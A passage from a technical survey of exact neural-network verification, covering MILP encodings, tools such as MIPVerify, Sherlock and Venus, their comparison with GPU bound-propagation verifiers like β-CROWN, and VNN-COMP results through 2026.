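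Lomuscio and Maganti tried their method on a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. The network takes the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole, and it has three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Its two outputs predict the reward for pushing the cart left and for pushing it right. They wrote four conditions under which the predicted reward should be clearly higher for pushing right. Gurobi proved three of them. For the fourth, it found a state near the left end of the track in which the controller pushes the wrong way. The slowest of the four queries took 0.04 seconds.

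In Lomuscio and Maganti's other tests, running time did not consistently increase with the number of binary variables. Two queries about a controller for a swinging two-part arm, with 173 and 192 binary variables, took 3 and 47 seconds. A query about a news classifier had 526 binary variables and took 40 seconds. The news query was easier because they fixed 950 of the 1,000 inputs and asked for an output that they knew some input could produce. The arm queries required searching a large part of the arm's possible states.

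### Resilience over every possible input

Cheng and colleagues ask a harder question, about all inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one. For each class m, they consider every input that the network confidently assigns to m. They look for the smallest change to one of these inputs, in l1 distance, that can make at least two other classes as likely as m. They call this distance the maximum resilience for class m.

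"Confidently" means that the probability of m is at least α times that of every other class. The probabilities come from softmax, which makes them proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the condition is linear in the scores:

score m − score j ≥ ln α for every other class j

The original input and the altered input are both unknown, so the MILP must describe the network's behaviour on each. The pipeline passes this model to CPLEX, another commercial solver, which searches on many processor cores at once.

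Cheng and colleagues computed exact resilience for networks with 15 to 70 hidden neurons. One network with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, built for a highway-driving simulation, took 2,247 seconds even though they parallelised the search 360 ways. They say the method sometimes depends on choosing a high α, which shrinks the set of inputs to search.

Queries about a single digit image were easier, and the networks used for them had 100 or 200 hidden neurons. With constants from interval arithmetic, the solver left 7 of 20 queries undecided after an hour. Cheng and colleagues then tightened the constants by solving small MILPs that covered two preceding layers at a time, and set the solver to branch on early layers first. This left only two queries undecided. But the extra preparation lengthened the run in all six queries where a violation existed, in one case from 0.4 to 152 seconds. Without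 it, the solver could find the violation in less time than the tighter bounds took to compute.

### Sherlock: climbing, then checking

Sherlock, the tool that Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, computes the range of a network's output over a polyhedron of inputs. A single MILP could maximise the output directly, but they considered this too expensive in practice. Sherlock instead uses fast local search to find high outputs and calls the MILP solver only to check whether anything higher exists. To find the upper end of the range within a tolerance δ, it works as follows:

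1. Choose an allowed input and run it through the network, which shows which neurons are active.
2. Compute the gradient of the output there. The network is linear on the region where the same neurons stay active, so an LP can find the highest output in that region. Repeat from the new input until the output stops rising, and call its value v.
3. Ask the MILP solver whether any allowed input gives an output of at least v + δ.
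4. If the solver finds one, return to step 2 and climb from there. Otherwise, report v + δ as the upper bound.

The example network, o = max(|x1|, |x2|), needs two rounds if x1 is restricted to [−1, 0.5]. Suppose δ = 0.1 and Sherlock starts at (0.3, 0.1). Both neurons are active, so o = x1, and the LP finds a maximum of 0.5, say at (0.5, 0). No local step improves on this. The MILP solver then searches for an input with an output of at least 0.6 and might return (−0.7, 0.2), where both neurons are inactive and o = −x1. The next LP raises the output to 1, at x1 = −1. The second MILP finds no output of 1.1 or more, so Sherlock reports 1.1, which is within δ of the true maximum.

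Dutta and colleagues prove that the loop always ends, because each successful MILP call raises the output by at least δ and the output can't rise above its maximum. The reported bound is never below the maximum and exceeds it by at most δ.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Sherlock estimates the range of a single output. Dutta and colleagues suggest verifying a classifier by computing a range for each class score. Separate ranges can only rule a class out, although they claim that a class can win exactly when these ranges allow it. For example, the earlier scores 3h + 2 and 3h + 1 have overlapping ranges, but the second never wins. Applying Sherlock to the difference between two scores avoids this error.

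Dutta and colleagues report that the tool scaled consistently to random networks of up to 250 neurons with sparse connections, but only up to 100 with dense ones. They also applied it to networks of up to 1,500 neurons.

### One image through MIPVerify

Tjeng and colleagues designed MIPVerify to settle images one at a time. Take an image of a 7, the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs from their ablation, and a limit of ε = 0.1 on the change to each pixel. The verifier proceeds as follows:

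1. It loads the trained weights and the image. If the classifier misreads the unaltered image, that image is already a counterexample.
2. It gives each of the 784 pixels a range. A pixel with value 0.95 may lie anywhere in [0.85, 1], and a black pixel in [0, 0.1].
3. It bounds the input sum of every neuron, first with intervals and then, where needed, with LPs. In an average image, 3,130 neurons turn out inactive, 1,553 active and 121 unstable.
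4. It bounds the ten class scores and drops the classes that can't have the highest score, which eliminates 6.57 classes on average.
5. It writes a MILP with binary variables for the unstable neurons and for the choice among the remaining wrong classes. The constraints require one of these classes to score higher than class 7.
6. Gurobi searches for a solution. If it proves that there is none, the image is robust. If it finds one, the pixel values in the solution form an altered image, and the user can run this through the network to confirm the error. After 1,200 seconds without either result, the image counts as undecided.

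Most images needed no branching, but the hardest took 1,387 nodes.

### Exact error rates

A classifier's adversarial error is the share of test images that it misclassifies, either unaltered or after some allowed alteration. Before MIPVerify, researchers could only bound this error, using attacks that find adversarial examples for the lower bound and incomplete verifiers for the upper bound. For the network with 4,804 ReLUs, the bounds were 4.11% and 5.82%. MIPVerify checked all 10,000 test images conclusively and found an error of exactly 4.38%. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as the first exact value for a digit classifier with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The run took about ten hours on eight processor cores, roughly as long as training the network on one graphics processor.

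They repeated this for three more networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist larger changes. The attack in the table follows the gradient from a random starting point in the box.

| ε | Error on unaltered images | Error found by the attack | Exact adversarial error | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 7.3 |
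| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 5.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the attack missed 27 vulnerable images, and at ε = 0.4 it missed 976. It failed most often when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the box. Judged by the attack alone, the network tested at ε = 0.4 would have seemed considerably more robust than it is.

Tjeng and colleagues also compared MIPVerify with Reluplex on finding the smallest change to a digit image that makes a classifier assign it to a chosen wrong class. On classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster. They took the Reluplex times from an earlier publication, so differences in hardware may explain part of the speedup, but hardly most of it. They could also use the exact answers to judge incomplete verifiers. For l∞ changes, the best distance that any of these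 verifiers could guarantee was less than half the true minimum.

### Why 500 ReLUs took longer than 48,064

The table lists seven of the networks Tjeng and colleagues verified. For all the digit classifiers, ε is 0.1. For the colour photographs, ε is 2/255 on the convolutional network and 8/255 on the residual network. The last column gives the share of images the solver left undecided.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable | Classes eliminated | Mean time (seconds) | Undecided |
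|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, large convolutional, LP bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46 | 0.01% |
| Digits, small convolutional, LP bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 | 0% |
| Digits, small convolutional, attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 136 | 3.00% |
| Digits, two layers of 200, attacks | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 | 0% |
| Digits, one layer of 500, semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312 | 16.45% |
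| Photographs, small convolutional, LP bound | 6,244 | 371 | 7.06 | 22 | 0.36% |
| Photographs, residual, LP bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15 | 0.31% |

The network with one layer of 500 neurons was the hardest. MIPVerify could only bound its adversarial error between 14.36% and 30.81%. For the network with 48,064 ReLUs, it bounded the error between 2.73% and 2.74% and left one image undecided.

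The larger network is tractable because more than 99% of its neurons are stable and need no binary variable. But the two networks have nearly the same number of unstable neurons, 312 and 298, so stability does not explain why the smaller one is so much harder. The difference shows in the bounds on the class scores, which eliminated about seven of the ten classes for the large network before the search began but none for the small one. For the small network, the solver therefore had to consider all nine wrong classes for every image. It explored an average of 4,641 nodes per image, compared with 8 for the large network, and the time limit cut many of the small network's searches short.

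Eliminating classes saves work, and it is also a sign of tight bounds. If the possible ranges of all ten scores overlap, the relaxation is loose at the output, where it needs to be tight. Neither the number of unstable neurons nor the number of eliminated classes predicts running time by itself. The residual network had 1,906 unstable neurons but averaged 15 seconds. In the digit classifier trained for ε = 0.4, the bounds eliminated an average of only 2.67 classes, yet the average time was 5 seconds. Nearly half of those images had an adversarial example, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds one.

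The training method probably explains much of the difference in tightness. Training "with an LP bound" means minimising an upper bound on the network's worst-case loss, computed from a linear relaxation much like MIPVerify's own. This makes the network robust in a way that MIPVerify can easily detect. The 500-neuron network was trained to minimise a bound from a semidefinite relaxation, a different kind of convex relaxation. A verifier based on that relaxation certified 372 of the images on which MIPVerify ran out of time. Combining the two sets of proofs would lower the upper bound on the error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

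Changing the weights while keeping all 500 neurons also made a large difference. After the pruning described earlier, MIPVerify showed that the error was between 15.03% and 18.26%.

### How Venus links neurons

Even if many neurons remain unstable, a verifier can reduce the search by finding combinations of active and inactive neurons that never occur. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues built this idea into Venus, a verifier that uses the Gurobi solver, in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). They define a neuron as dependent on another if fixing the other neuron's state also fixes its own.

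As a small case, let x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and let two neurons in the same layer have the input sums

s1 = x1 − 0.5

s2 = −x1 + 0.2·x2

Both neurons are unstable. Venus bounds each sum at the inputs where the other is zero. Where s1 = 0, x1 = 0.5, so s2 lies between −0.7 and −0.3. Where s2 = 0, x1 = 0.2·x2, so s1 also lies between −0.7 and −0.3. Because both ranges are negative, Venus concludes that neuron 2 is inactive whenever neuron 1 is active.

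To see why, suppose that some input C makes both sums positive. We can then draw a line to C from an input where s2 = 0 and s1 is negative. The box contains the whole line, and both sums are linear in the inputs, so s1 passes through zero at a point where s2 is already positive. This contradicts the range just computed. Three similar rules cover the other pairs of states, such as "if neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 2 is active".

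Venus writes the result as a dependency cut on the binary variables:

z1 + z2 ≤ 1

This cut removes one of the four combinations, so when the solver branches and sets z1 = 1, it can immediately set z2 = 0. The cut can also tighten the LP relaxation. At the input (0, 1), the big-M constraints allow y1 = 0.25 and y2 = 0.7, although the real outputs are 0 and 0.2. The relaxed values require z1 = 0.5 and z2 ≈ 0.58, whose sum exceeds 1, so the cut excludes them.

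The rule is simpler between consecutive layers. When a neuron becomes inactive, its output is fixed at 0, which narrows the ranges of the sums it feeds into. Suppose a neuron computes y1 − y2, with y1 in [0, 2] and y2 in [0, 1], so the sum ranges from −1 to 2. If the earlier neuron that outputs y2 is inactive, then y2 = 0 and the sum can't be negative, so the later neuron is active.

Few such links exist before the search starts. Botoeva and colleagues therefore look for them during branch and bound, after the solver has already fixed some neurons and the remaining bounds have become tighter. A link found this way holds only in that part of the search, and the cut has to switch itself off elsewhere. If Venus finds the link above after the solver has set z3 = 1 and z4 = 0, the cut is

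z1 + z2 ≤ 1 + (1 − z3) + z4

If z3 or z4 has a different value, the right-hand side is at least 2 and the cut has no effect. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* later applied the idea of dependencies to branching.

### Splitting the inputs before calling the solver

Venus first divides the input region. It tries halving the range of each input in turn and chooses the split that gives the highest average share of stable neurons across the two halves. It repeats this on each half until the gain from another split no longer justifies the extra subproblems. For each final piece, it computes neuron bounds by bound propagation, writes a big-M encoding and solves it with Gurobi. During the search, it adds dependency cuts and the ideal cuts of Anderson and colleagues. The pieces can be solved in parallel, and finding a violation in any of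 them ends the run.

Splitting the input region works well for a network with few inputs, such as an ACAS Xu network with five, because halving a few input ranges shrinks the region substantially. In a 784-pixel image, halving the range of one pixel changes very little.

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify and two specialised verifiers of the time, Neurify and Marabou. They tested the tools on the ACAS Xu networks, a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, and a photograph classifier with 2,048 neurons in three layers. Each query had a one-hour limit, and each set of queries had a 24-hour limit. The table gives the number of queries each tool solved.

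| Queries | Venus | NSVerify | Neurify | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (100) | 100 | 95 | 65 | 0 |
| Photographs (100) | 100 | 100 | 76 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (172) | 170 | 6 | 167 | 156 |

Botoeva and colleagues claim that Venus is at least ten times as fast as competing methods, but it was only 4.5 times as fast as NSVerify on the digits and 8 times as fast on the photographs. Neurify was the fastest tool at finding counterexamples, but it failed to solve 35 of the queries on digits because it ran out of memory.

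The dependency cuts played no part in the ACAS Xu results, because Botoeva and colleagues switched them off there. On the digits, they tested the features separately:

| Features added to big-M | Queries solved | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 13,555 |
| Splitting | 98 | 11,410 |
| Dependency cuts | 98 | 9,729 |
| Ideal cuts | 100 | 6,778 |
| All | 100 | 5,953 |

With ideal cuts, Venus saved the most total time and solved the two hardest images. On the images that every version solved, dependency cuts reduced the average time from 38 to 26 seconds, while ideal cuts reduced it only to 36. These figures come from one network and 100 images, so the ranking could differ elsewhere. Even without any of these features, Venus was twice as fast as NSVerify, probably because it computes tighter neuron bounds.

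### The input region and the training method

NSVerify solved 95 of 100 queries about a digit classifier with 1,024 ReLUs, but only 6 of 172 about ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. The ACAS Xu networks were harder to verify despite being smaller because their properties cover large parts of the input space, whereas the digit queries allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.05.

Verification can be hardest at intermediate region sizes. When Botoeva and colleagues varied the allowed change per pixel from 0.01 to 0.2, Venus was slowest between 0.05 and 0.07, where the neuron bounds are already loose but adversarial examples are still rare or absent. With smaller changes, the bounds are tight and proofs are short, while with larger ones, many images have adversarial examples that are easy to find.

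How large a box the bounds can handle depends on how the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues increased ε for the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, which was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1. The number of unstable neurons rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. A network with the same architecture but trained on adversarial examples took almost 40 times as long to verify at ε = 0.1.

The total number of neurons still affects the build time, because the verifier has to bound every one of them. The two convolutional digit classifiers trained with LP bounds rarely required branching, but the one with ten times as many ReLUs took 13 times as long per image. That growth is roughly proportional, whereas the worst case is exponential. The number of ReLUs therefore helps predict how long the verifier takes to prepare the MILP, but is a poor predictor of whether the solver can solve it.

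The result for the residual network with 107,496 ReLUs is limited by the network's poor accuracy. Fewer than 2% of its neurons were unstable in an average box, but it misclassified 72.93% of the unaltered photographs, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten classes. Those photographs need no proof, because each is already a counterexample. Of the 2,707 photographs that the network classified correctly, MIPVerify proved 2,240 robust, found adversarial examples for 436, and ran out of time on 31.

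## Comparisons with specialised verifiers, 2018 to 2026

In 2020, Venus solved more queries than two specialised verifiers of the time. α,β-CROWN, a verifier built mainly on bound propagation, won the field's annual competition in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Such verifiers use branch and bound, as MILP solvers do, but compute the bound for each subproblem differently. Processing far more subproblems per second is the usual explanation for their lead, but only a partial one, because in a 2018 comparison the winning specialised verifier took about a hundred times longer per subproblem than Gurobi.

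### Bounding a subproblem without a linear program

A MILP solver normally solves an LP at each node of its search, and the leading LP solvers run mostly on CPUs. *Enforcing convex constraints in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) explains that such solvers aim for numerically precise solutions and rely on sparse linear algebra, which GPUs can't easily accelerate. When a MILP solver branches, it can tighten the limits on individual variables, but the coefficients l and u in the big-M constraints usually keep the values that the modeller computed at the start.

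Specialised verifiers replace the LP with bound propagation, which a GPU can carry out for many subproblems at once. Plain bound propagation ignores the conditions that branching adds. Suppose a verifier is computing a lower bound on the output o of the example network in the subproblem where both neurons are active, so that o = x1. Plain bound propagation takes the minimum of x1 over the whole square, which is −1. But x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least zero in this subproblem, so x1 can't be negative, and an LP solver would find the correct bound of 0.

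Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, showed how to include these conditions without an LP solver. Their method, β-CROWN, subtracts a multiple of each one from the output:

o ≥ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2), with β1 ≥ 0 and β2 ≥ 0

Neither subtracted term can be negative in this subproblem, so the minimum of the right-hand side over the square is a valid lower bound. If both multipliers are 0, the bound is −1. If both are 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, so the bound is 0, which is exact.

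β-CROWN looks for good multipliers by gradient ascent, and adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines at the same time. It can stop after a few steps because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound. Wang and colleagues prove that the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the optimum of the triangle LP with the same neuron bounds and split conditions. If the split conditions contradict one another, suitable multipliers raise the bound without limit, so the verifier can recognise the subproblem as impossible and discard it.

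A specialised verifier can also recompute the neuron bounds after a split. In the example network, this lowers the triangle bound on o from 2 to 5/3 when a split restricts x1 to [0, 1].

According to Zhou and colleagues, however, existing GPU verifiers mostly kept the neuron bounds from the start of the search and improved only the bound on the final output. Recomputing the neuron bounds could take 10 seconds per subproblem for a network with about 6,200 neurons in three layers. Their Clip-and-Verify method instead uses the split conditions to shrink the input box, then evaluates stored linear bounds over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. A more thorough version tightens selected neuron bounds directly. In one test it took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, limited to ten simplex iterations, took 2.47 seconds to produce bounds of similar accuracy.

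### Nodes per second against nodes needed

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a MILP solver processes 20 nodes per second and needs 1,000 nodes for a proof, so the proof takes 50 seconds. A GPU verifier processes 2,000 nodes per second, but because its bounds are looser, it must branch more deeply before it can discard a subproblem. Each extra level of branching roughly doubles the number of nodes.

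| Extra levels | Nodes for the GPU verifier | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 4 |
| 6 | 64,000 | 32 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 512 |

Seven extra levels of branching cancel a hundredfold advantage in speed per node, so faster nodes help only if their bounds are nearly as tight as the LP's. Similarly, if refreshing neuron bounds makes each node 30 times slower, it has to save about five levels to reduce the total time.

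The calculation also assumes that there are enough open subproblems to keep the GPU busy, which may not be true of a small problem. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for attacks that alter only a few pixels. The verifier passes the subproblems it can't split further to Gurobi. On the smallest network in the tests, with three altered pixels, replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made the verifier ten times slower on average. The paper doesn't explain why, but possible causes include idle GPU capacity and the time needed to set up each search.

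### Fewer nodes on the same processor

Bunel and colleagues compared verifiers on a single CPU core, with a limit of two hours per property. Their MILP tool, MIPplanet, computed neuron bounds with LPs and solved the big-M encoding with Gurobi. Their specialised verifier, BaBSB, split the input region instead of the neurons. It estimated the bounds that each possible split would give, chose the best split, and then rebuilt the neuron bounds and the LP relaxation for each new subproblem.

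On a shallow network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, most tools solved all 500 problems in about ten seconds, and MIPplanet was among the fastest. On the deeper ACAS Xu networks, BaBSB solved 98.4% of the 188 properties within one hour. Reluplex, the best of the existing approaches tested, which included MIPplanet, solved 79.3% in two hours.

The table gives the average time per node on 20 of the ACAS Xu properties.

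| Verifier | Seconds per node |
|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 |
| Planet | 0.0015 |

BaBSB performed best because it needed far fewer nodes. Better choices of where to split reduced the number of nodes about tenfold, and most of the remaining advantage came from recomputing the bounds for each subproblem. Bunel and colleagues tested a version that used the same neuron splitting and triangle relaxation as Planet, Ehlers' verifier, but recomputed the bounds in this way, and it did much better than Planet.

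Splitting the inputs works well on the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. The result also depends on Bunel and colleagues' own implementation of the MILP method, since no public one was available at the time.

### The same branching rule with cheaper bounds

By 2021, comparisons used larger networks and GPUs. Wang and colleagues compared methods on three classifiers of colour photographs, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The table shows the percentage of properties each method solved, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

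| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | 32 (2,850) | 54 (2,418) | 60 (2,302) |
| Branch and bound with LPs | 64 (2,368) | 51 (2,871) | 61 (2,751) |
| ERAN | 95 (806) | 91 (632) | 100 (546) |
| Fast-and-Complete | 83 (695) | 91 (496) | 99 (106) |
| β-CROWN, same branching rule as the LP version | 94 (226) | 97 (118) | 100 (6.1) |
| β-CROWN, newer branching rule | 97 (118) | 98 (78) | 100 (5.7) |

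A specialised search that used LPs did not consistently beat the MILP solver. It did much better than MIPplanet on Base, but the two were nearly equal on Wide and Deep. Replacing the LPs made a larger difference. Fast-and-Complete instead runs CROWN on a GPU without using the split conditions, and β-CROWN adds those conditions.

On Base, the version with LPs averaged 1,021 subproblems in 2,368 seconds, or roughly 0.4 per second. β-CROWN with the same branching rule averaged about 510,000 in 226 seconds, or more than 2,000 per second. This fits the usual explanation that β-CROWN explores many more subproblems and spends much less time on each.

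On the Deep network, however, β-CROWN also needed fewer subproblems. It averaged 205 and finished every property, while the version with LPs averaged 401 and timed out on 39% of properties. β-CROWN's bounds must have been at least as useful as the LP's here. This is consistent with the theorem about equal bounds, which assumes that both methods use the same neuron bounds, because β-CROWN can start with better ones.

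These figures don't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware, because Wang and colleagues took most of the competitors' results from earlier publications and the methods ran on different machines. ERAN, which implements the joint relaxations of Singh and colleagues, solved almost as many properties as β-CROWN but took longer. Its relaxations are tighter and take more computation, so a verifier could solve most of these properties without processing branch-and-bound nodes very quickly.

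Given time to search, verifiers with quickly computed bounds also outperform those that use tighter relaxations without a full search. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons, β-CROWN verified 69.9% of the images, compared with 51.0% for PRIMA. On one with eight layers of 200 neurons, the shares were 73.5% and 62.4%. Wang and colleagues used MILP to tighten some neuron bounds in the small fully connected networks before the search began, so it contributed to these results.

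### The competition results

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken place every year since 2020. Participants submit tools and propose sets of problems, called benchmarks, and the organisers run the tools on rented machines. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) records that the networks and properties became larger and more complex each year.

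Tools that relied heavily on MILP or LP solvers were competitive in the early years. ERAN's results in the table above come from the 2020 competition. Venus2, a later version of Venus, also took part. Zhou and colleagues compare results on a benchmark of 30 problems. Venus2 solved 17 in an average of 387 seconds, and β-CROWN, run on their hardware, solved 20 in an average of 29 seconds. Their Clip-and-Verify method, combined with cuts, solved 27.

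*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) give the placings for those three years. The table shows the top five and whether each team chose a machine with a GPU.

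| Place | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | α,β-CROWN (GPU) |
| 2 | PyRAT (CPU) | NeuralSAT (GPU) | Vibecheck (GPU) |
| 3 | Marabou (CPU) | PyRAT (CPU) | PyRAT (GPU) |
| 4 | nnenum (CPU) | CORA (GPU) | NeuralSAT (GPU) |
| 5 | NNV (CPU) | NNV (GPU) | NNV (GPU) |

In 2024, tools running on CPU machines placed second to fifth, so a good result did not require a GPU. By 2026, the top eight tools all used GPU machines. nnenum, which stayed on a CPU machine, fell from fourth place to sixth and then eleventh. Hardware may not be the main reason for its fall, because nnenum also gave 58 incorrect results in 2026, and the organisers deduct 150 points for each one.

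The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them and Vibecheck 3,108, followed by PyRAT with 2,679. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in 2025, the best tools combined branch and bound with linear bound propagation on GPUs.

Many of the problems can be solved without a branching search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, only runs a gradient-based attack and then computes a CROWN or α-CROWN bound. It solved 1,551 problems (46%), two thirds of them by finding counterexamples. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

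*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists many properties of vision transformers, a type of image classifier, that Marabou reported as proved and α,β-CROWN left undecided. Marabou applied bound propagation to these networks and then passed the problem to the solver Gurobi. These reported proofs are unreliable because, as Brix and colleagues later noted, Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected. The vision transformers also include operations that a MILP can't encode exactly, so the case has limited bearing on ReLU encodings.

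### Solvers inside the current tools

None of the 2026 entrants describes its main method as writing the whole network as a MILP and giving it to a solver. But three of the top four use a commercial solver for part of their work:

- α,β-CROWN uses a MILP encoding for smaller networks, with neuron bounds from α-CROWN. It needs a Gurobi licence for some benchmarks.
- Vibecheck includes MILP solving among several methods, alongside its own GPU-based branch and bound. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.
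- NeuralSAT uses Gurobi to solve LPs within a search based on logical reasoning.

Further down the ranking, Bright can pass selected subproblems to a MILP solver. nnenum uses GLPK for its LPs, and n2v uses HiGHS, another open-source solver. The descriptions of PyRAT and CORA, which placed third and sixth, mention neither MILP nor LP solving.

The tools differ in how much work they leave to the solver. The competition doesn't separately count the problems that the solver settled, and that number can't be inferred from the fact that a tool requires a solver licence. The results therefore show that the leading teams still find solvers useful, but not how far their scores would fall without them.

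### Verifiers that solve different problems

An overall ranking can hide differences between tools. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier. Every pixel could change by up to 0.012, and each query had a one-hour time limit. CPU tools had one core and 3 GB of memory. All tools used their default settings, as a new user probably would.

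The table shows how many queries each GPU verifier solved on the ReLU networks without max-pooling, out of 2,500 per image type. BaDNB grew out of the work of Bunel and colleagues, and MN-BaB uses joint relaxations of several neurons.

| Verifier | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of the three | 2,308 | 2,364 |
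| All three | 948 | 1,048 |

α,β-CROWN solved the most queries about digits and BaDNB the fewest, but each query that α,β-CROWN solved was also solved by MN-BaB or BaDNB. BaDNB solved the most queries about photographs, including 250 that no other tool in the set solved.

The CPU tools differed even more. No query about a photograph was solved by all five, although at least one tool solved 972 of them and the best, Neurify, solved 915 in an hour. Running Neurify and another verifier, VeriNet, for half an hour each solved 963. BaBSB, which had done so well on ACAS Xu in 2018, solved the fewest digit queries, 358, probably because it splits the inputs and an image has hundreds of them.

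Some of these differences come from software rather than methods. Many of the digit queries that Neurify missed involved networks whose input format it couldn't read. König also could not include MIPVerify, because the common interface for the CPU tools didn't support robustness queries for it. The study therefore provides no direct evidence of how a pure MILP verifier would complement the others. It suggests that a user with an unusual network should try several tools before accepting the competition's ranking.

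### What the competition can measure

VNN-COMP gives stronger evidence than a table of times copied from different papers, because the organisers run every tool on the same problems and on machines of equal cost, and they check the counterexamples. But each team chooses its tool's settings and can adapt them to the benchmarks, so the results show what experts can achieve with their own tools. König's tests are closer to ordinary use. Ladner and colleagues list reducing the amount of tuning as an idea for future competitions.

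For the same cost, a team in 2026 could choose either 64 virtual processors without a GPU or 32 with one. König points out that comparing tools is difficult even when the price is fair, because a CPU tool can run a separate query on each core, while a GPU tool uses the whole GPU for one query. Someone with thousands of queries would care about how many are solved per hour, which a comparison of single queries doesn't measure.

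Short time limits may also favour fast search. Limits in the 2026 main track averaged 141 seconds per problem, while Tjeng and colleagues' experiments allowed 20 minutes and those of Bunel and Wang allowed an hour or more. A MILP verifier may spend much of 141 seconds computing bounds and writing the model. Participants also vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, so problems that suit none of their tools may get few votes.

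The organisers have practical reasons for these rules. The total time limit for a benchmark is normally six hours, and Ladner and colleagues mention the high cost of running a growing number of tools and benchmarks on rented machines. The team behind the CORA benchmark also set a short time limit to encourage faster methods, arguing that proofs taking several days are often hard to justify in practice. Since 2024, the organisers have awarded no bonus for speed, so a tool that finishes just inside the limit scores as much as one that finishes immediately.

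Some benchmarks also disadvantage the leading tool, α,β-CROWN. One set of 60 problems from 2026 includes 18 that it had failed to solve within 1,000 seconds and 18 that had taken it more than 100 seconds. In earlier comparisons, the MILP approach did poorly even with longer time limits. In 2021, MIPplanet left between 40% and 68% of properties unsolved with an hour for each, so short limits may widen the gap but don't account for all of it.

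### Linear programming on GPUs

MILP solvers could narrow the gap with specialised verifiers if LP solvers ran as efficiently on GPUs as bound propagation does. PDLP, the best-known attempt to achieve this, uses a first-order method, which improves a solution through repeated simple steps instead of the more complex calculations of the simplex method. Researchers had long considered first-order methods too inaccurate for general use, but *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes promising results for PDLP's GPU versions.

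Solving one large LP quickly is a different task from solving thousands of small, related ones during a search. *B³-PWL* (2026) notes that most GPU work on LPs has accelerated single LPs, and that GPUs still play a limited role in exact LP-based branch and bound. It introduces a branch-and-bound solver for optimisation problems with piecewise-linear functions, which solves the LPs at its nodes in batches on a GPU. ReLU is piecewise linear, so a similar method might work for verification.

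The competition shows little sign of such a change so far. The 2026 entrants that name an LP solver use Gurobi, GLPK or HiGHS, and none mentions solving its LPs on a GPU.

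## Experiments that combine MILP with bound propagation

MIPplanet solved only 32% to 60% of the properties on the Base, Wide and Deep photograph classifiers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, used a similar pipeline with better neuron bounds. They computed the bounds with α-CROWN, wrote the big-M encoding and gave it to Gurobi with the same one-hour limit. Gurobi solved 97% of the properties on Base and all of them on Wide and Deep. A newer solver and 16 processor cores may explain part of the improvement.

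This pipeline was still slower than β-CROWN, but it needed far fewer branches, averaging about 8,500 per property on Base compared with 208,000 for β-CROWN. Zhang and colleagues found that the cuts the solver adds before branching could often settle a property with little branching. The pipeline did less well on larger networks. On CNN-B-Adv, a photograph classifier with 16,634 ReLUs, it proved 27% of the images robust, compared with 46.5% for β-CROWN.

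These results suggest using MILP for only part of the work. One option is to use cuts from a solver in bound propagation on a GPU. Another is to use MILP to tighten the neuron bounds.

### A multiplier for each cut

β-CROWN brings a split condition into bound propagation by giving it a nonnegative multiplier. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, extends this to any linear inequality on the variables of the MILP.

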